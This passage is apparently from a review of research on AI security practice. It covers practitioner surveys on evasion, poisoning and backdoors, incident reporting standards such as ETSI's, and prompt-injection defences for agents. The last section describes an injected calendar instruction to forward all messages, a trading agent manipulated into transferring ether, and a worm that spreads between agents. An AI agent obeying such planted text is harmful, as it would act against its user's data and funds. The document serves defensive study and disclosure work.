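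The mismatch for poisoning is similar. In 13 of 16 papers covered by an earlier survey of the field, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. The researchers used the share of participants' data that came from public sources, such as the internet, as a substitute for the share an attacker could change, which they did not ask about. Fewer than 10.7% of participants got 10–30% of their data from public sources, and 30.3% used no public data.

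The share of training data taken from public sources is an imperfect substitute for the share an attacker controls. The attacker's real share is probably smaller, since nobody controls everything that a company downloads. But restricting access to the finished dataset does not prevent tampering with the web pages it came from. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 10% still took more than three quarters of it from public sources. An attacker can also offer a ready-made model with a backdoor, since 48.1% of participants further trained models from third parties.

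Grosse's claim that research and practice diverge is therefore strongest when applied to the number of queries and the amount of data that attacks use. Published attacks describe real vulnerabilities, but often use more queries or more poisoned data than an outsider would get. The researchers recommend studying evasion and model stealing attacks that use fewer than 100 queries, and poisoning and backdoor attacks that alter less than 10% of the data. They also want more work on attacks prepared on one model and then used on another whose outputs the attacker can't see.

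The researchers also looked for reasons why some companies give more access than others. Neither knowledge of security nor company size was significantly linked to access. They conclude that security is not the main factor in these decisions, and that regulation is needed to prevent incidents. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second needs evidence that regulation would change the decisions, which they did not collect.

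### Views on the EU's AI Act

Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese (2024) interviewed 21 companies about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, for *Voices from the Frontline*. The companies were positive overall, but said they needed more staff and information. They also wanted finer-grained rules and more input from AI experts.

They were judging a law that did not yet apply. It entered into force in August 2024, seven months after the paper was presented, and its obligations have been taking effect in stages. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke (2026) found that developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have rarely referred to the Act explicitly since then. When they do, they mostly claim compliance or assign responsibility, for example to downstream users. These developers are a different population from the 21 companies, but the finding suggests that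 a favourable opinion of the law may not lead to much visible action.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 professionals, 73% of whom were working on projects that the Act affects. Interviewing such people now would be more informative than the earlier interviews, because these professionals have had to deal with actual obligations.

### Who answered, and what they could have noticed

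The survey of 139 practitioners may overstate concern about AI security, because the people who answer such a survey are not a random sample. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had not encountered the problem or did not find it relevant. The researchers also recruited from a community for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's library for testing models, who presumably think about attacks more than most practitioners.

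Confidentiality, by contrast, may have led the survey to undercount attacks. One person refused to take part for that reason, and a company that has suffered a serious attack has more to hide. The survey may also miss attacks because up to 35 of its participants were academics without industry experience, who had no company system to report on.

The 2023 survey was broader and did not require participants to have an interest in security. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6%, but that estimate assumes random sampling, and they recruited through LinkedIn, Slack and their own contacts. Large differences, such as 4.1% against 34.6% for the two kinds of evasion, would remain even with considerable bias, but differences of a few points might not.

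Unnoticed attacks are a harder problem because practitioners can't report them. A sabotaged labelling project eventually produces a bad model that somebody has to explain, but a competitor who copies a model through ordinary queries may leave nothing that the owner would recognise as an attack. Self-reports therefore probably overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice.

The 2023 survey asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, with about half between 25 and 75. The researchers decided the answers carried too little information to use.

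The data are also becoming dated. The two surveys are from 2022 and 2023, and Kakkad and colleagues drew some of the professionals in their 2026 study from a 2023 conference. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing and sending email for a user, were not yet widely used then. Grosse and her co-authors also did not send the 2023 questionnaire to people who said they only worked with tools such as ChatGPT.

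Agents make the survey's main question harder to answer. A company that lets no outsiders query its agent could truthfully report "no access", even though the agent reads web pages and messages that strangers wrote.

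## Records of real attacks, reporting standards and AI agents

The surveys gave a rough count of attacks but few details about each one. Published reports of real attacks also often leave out important facts about the company and what its system did. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected incidents, for a total of 32 cases.

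They looked at what the attackers targeted and wanted, what caused the incidents and what might have prevented them. The attacker's goal is often hard to establish. If a report mentions only that somebody got past a bank's fraud detector, the reader can't tell whether that person was a thief, a curious customer or a security researcher.

Many of the incidents happened because somebody neglected established good practice in security or privacy. This fits the survey of 139 practitioners, who reported more ordinary attacks than clear attacks on models. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control may help against attacks aimed directly at a model, but they found little research on good practice for such attacks.

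Thirty-two cases can show that a certain kind of incident occurs, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample of that size, an estimate that half of incidents share a cause would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. This sample was not random, and like the surveys, it probably overrepresents attacks that are easy to notice.

Larger collections exist, but they also include incidents that aren't attacks. The 2026 version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), which Grosse co-wrote, compares nine collections. The OECD's monitor has more than 16,600 entries and the AI Incident Database more than 1,500. Most of the nine rely on news articles and also cover unethical uses of AI. The collection of 32 is the only one based on anonymous reports. Some companies are probably more willing to talk anonymously, but outsiders can't check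 what they say.

### Why the rules for software bugs fit badly

*Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer and colleagues including Grosse, argues that the established route for disclosing flaws in ordinary software does not suit AI. On that route, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the maker gets an agreed period to fix it. The flaw then becomes public with a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that dates from 1999.

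They begin by noting that different models share the same flaws. A CVE entry usually describes a bug in a particular program, but evasion can affect almost any model that takes inputs from outside. An entry stating that one company's image classifier is open to evasion would add almost nothing new. A particular altered image is more informative, because it may fool one model and fail on another that learned slightly different features. They conclude that reports should concentrate on incidents and record which weaknesses the attacker exploited in each.

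AI flaws are also hard to fix. A high-definition colour image consists of 1,280 × 720 × 3 values, nearly 2.8 million, and an attacker can change any combination of them. Nobody can test all the combinations, and the more reliable defences work mainly on small models. A waiting period before publication is much less useful if it ends without a fix. If every altered input can cause an incident, a procedure that brings together engineers, lawyers and press officers for each one will also soon be overloaded.

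It is also hard to establish why a model failed. The cause may be bad training data, a reused model, tampered code or an input unlike anything in the training data, and the same input doesn't always reproduce the failure. The backdoor-like patterns that Grosse found in untampered networks are part of the evidence for this difficulty. A company may be unable to prove that anybody attacked it, which also leaves it unclear who is liable.

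The last main premise is confidentiality. Other companies could learn most from an incident by rerunning the attack on the original model and data, but both may be trade secrets. The paper suggests demonstrating the underlying mechanism on a public model instead. For example, if a certain string of characters makes a company's chatbot repeat private training data, the company could show the same attack on a model that anyone can download. The paper acknowledges that this requires the company to find the real cause, which may be impossible.

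Two further differences affect what a report has to contain. First, the same model can serve very different purposes, which affects how dangerous its errors are. Mistaking red for green, for example, is much more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. Second, it can be unclear whether an attack exploited the AI or the surrounding computer system. Practitioners in the interviews often missed this distinction.

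The argument is most convincing for evasion. A backdoor in a downloadable model is more like an ordinary bug, because the model has a version number and someone can withdraw it and warn its users. The existing reporting process may need only modest changes to handle such cases.

### Shared attack data and an independent body

One of the group's proposals is the disclosure dataset, for which organisations would collect harmful inputs, such as prompts that had got past a chatbot's safeguards, and release them in batches. Other companies could test their own systems on the whole batch. Because nothing becomes public until the batch is ready, the affected provider has some time to restrict access or add other protection.

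This proposal's weakness is that a file of working attacks also helps attackers. The delay is useful only if the provider can act in the meantime, and it may have few options for some of these flaws.

The group also suggests that an independent third party could assemble the batches, receive confidential models under a non-disclosure agreement, verify incidents and publish only the general findings. MITRE, the American non-profit that manages CVE, has drafted its own scheme for sharing AI incidents and would be an obvious candidate, but the group sees MITRE's recent budget cuts as a sign of how fragile such an arrangement can be.

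They concede a more basic problem, that few people have a reason to report. With ordinary software, the company wants to fix its bugs, and the researcher who finds one gets credit. With AI, the provider may have no fix, customers who use somebody else's model can't repair it themselves, and researchers may get into legal trouble for probing it. Companies also fear for their reputation and trade secrets. The authors therefore doubt that many will report incidents unless the law requires it, and say regulators may have to provide the incentive.

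### Accidents and attacks

In August 2025, Grosse and Sean McGregor, who wrote the founding paper on the AI Incident Database, published *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* on the OECD's blog. They argue that the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents of every kind, then in development, lacks information that security staff need.

One of Grosse and McGregor's examples of an accident is a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a licence plate, and officials then fined an unrelated person. If somebody had designed the shirt to fool the camera, the harm would be the same, but investigators would also want to know how easy the shirt is to make, how many people know the trick and which other cameras share the same components. Grosse and McGregor raise these questions about people who change their appearance to avoid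 detection by a home security camera.

The answers matter for deciding what to publish. If attackers already know about a weakness, a public warning does little harm. If hardly anyone knows, it is safer to keep quiet until the affected systems have a patch. This rule comes from ordinary cybersecurity, but the patch may never come, which is the problem described in *Mind the Gap*.

Grosse and McGregor suggest either adding attack-specific questions to the OECD framework or handling security incidents through a separate but compatible process. They don't want security reporting rules to apply to every incident, because demanding details of an attack after a robot accident would only distract from what happened. But people often can't tell at first whether there was an attacker, so separate processes would need a clear way to transfer cases between them.

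### A form for reporting attacks

Grosse and her co-authors have also designed such a set of questions, which they call a taxonomy. It has changed considerably since they first posted it in 2024. In the fifth version, from 2026, Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights (including intellectual property rights), or damage to property, communities or the environment. An attack stopped before it does harm is therefore not an incident, although the weakness behind it can still have a record.

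The group started in mid-2024 with twelve calls of 30 to 60 minutes each, asking experts from AI testing, the security industry, governance and market oversight for their "wish list". Half of the experts wanted basic information about the model, such as its type. The group compared the wishes with existing databases, the research literature and model cards (standard fact sheets about a model). Twelve calls are a reasonable way to collect ideas, but they can't show how many companies would be willing to answer the resulting questions.

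Vulnerabilities and incidents have separate records, and each record can link to several of the other kind. Suppose two companies download the same image model, which contains a backdoor, and build it into their products. If attackers exploit the backdoor in both products, one vulnerability record links to two incident records. If one of the attacks also exploits a second vulnerability, the record of that incident links to two vulnerability records.

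The vulnerability record covers the model and its exact version, its intended use, where its parts came from, and what an attack could target. In the example, the version number and supply chain would help find other companies that had downloaded the same model. The incident record describes the event and its consequences.

To test whether different people would fill in the form in the same way, three of the authors coded five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that two people both chose by the number that at least one of them chose:

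$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one coder labels an incident "chatbot", "poisoning", "public data" and "offensive output", and another chooses "chatbot", "poisoning", "public data" and "lost customers", they share three of the five different labels used, so the index is 0.6. It is 1 if they choose the same labels and 0 if they have none in common.

The coders' agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. With ChatGPT as a coder, it was about 0.55. If two coders choose ten labels each, the drop from 0.71 to 0.55 means that they share only about one label fewer, about seven instead of slightly more than eight. The researchers still consider automatic labelling to be of limited use.

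The human coders' result is encouraging but probably too favourable, because they had helped to design the form. A better test would be to have a security officer fill it in after an attack without having seen it before. Five incidents are also very few, and the Jaccard index, unlike the measure in the interview study, does not correct for chance agreement.

A form this detailed could be criticized as bureaucratic. *Mind the Gap* acknowledges this and replies that only large amounts of detail can show whether an attack would work on other systems. The taxonomy adds that reporters may skip any question and remain anonymous, and that existing model cards could supply much of the information. This makes the form easier to use, but companies will probably skip the questions about confidential matters, including some whose answers would be the most useful to others.

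### What has become a standard

It is unclear from the 2026 version whether the taxonomy is already part of a standard. In the abstract, Bieringer and colleagues call it the scientific basis for "an established industry standard". Elsewhere they write that the standards body ETSI selected it as a basis in late 2025, but also discuss what could happen "if our taxonomy gains acceptance as an ETSI standard".

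In August 2025, ETSI notified the International Telecommunication Union of the project under the name AI Common Incident Expression (ETSI, 2025). ETSI published two of three planned parts in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (ETSI, 2026) sets up a shared directory in which organisations can list incident databases, specifications and similar resources. It also notes a basic difference between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security, much as Grosse and McGregor had argued.

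ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains a general incident form based on the OECD framework, with 30 fields, eight of them mandatory. One optional field records whether the incident was unintended or wrongful, and another records the steps to reproduce it, but the form has no separate field for the kind of attack or for what the attacker could access. It requires the submitter's name, address and email, whereas the taxonomy allows anonymous reports.

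Neither part includes the taxonomy in its numbered references. It fits most naturally in Part 3, titled "Security Container". In June 2026, ETSI's *TC SAI* committee page listed Parts 1 and 2 among its recent documents, but not Part 3. ETSI has therefore most likely chosen the taxonomy as the basis for a part it had not published by then, and the word "established" was premature.

In Europe, the law creates pressure for a common form. Under the AI Act provisions that ETSI reproduces in Part 1, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if somebody has died. The Act leaves the technical details to standards bodies.

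### AI agents

One of the attacks that Grosse and McGregor list targeted an AI trading agent. Somebody allegedly entered fraudulent prompts through a dashboard, and the agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. Whether this was mainly an attack on the AI or an ordinary break-in depends on how the attacker reached the dashboard.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025), which Grosse co-authored, proposes defences that do not rely on the language model recognising the attack. The main idea is to restrict the agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any harmful action.

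One way is to have the agent settle on a plan before it reads anything other than the user's request. Suppose a user asks it to email tomorrow's appointments to a colleague. The agent commits to two steps, opening the calendar and sending one email to that colleague. If a stranger's calendar invitation contains the words "forward all messages to this address", the agent doesn't forward them, because that step is not in the plan. The stranger might still be able to change the text of the email.

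Having to follow a fixed plan makes the agent less flexible. If a calendar entry says that the details of a meeting are in a shared document, the agent can't open the document unless it had already planned to. Stricter designs prevent more attacks but leave the agent able to do less, so the authors recommend building agents for particular tasks instead of general assistants. Grosse's early detectors failed against attackers who knew about them, but knowing about these designs helps an attacker much less, because the limits on the agent's actions hold even if the attacker fools the model.

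Agents also make incidents harder to report. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues point out that an agent may contain several models, so a report has to identify the right one. The cause may also lie in the agent's surroundings or in an earlier step. They cite an experimental AI "worm" that spreads when one infected agent passes malicious text to the next. The agent that does the damage may then be several steps away from the one the attacker reached.

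The authors knew of no reporting procedure that captures all this. In early 2026 they began collecting feedback from another 20 experts to adapt the taxonomy to AI agents, and they are categorizing incidents involving agents listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The 2026 version still describes this extension as future work.
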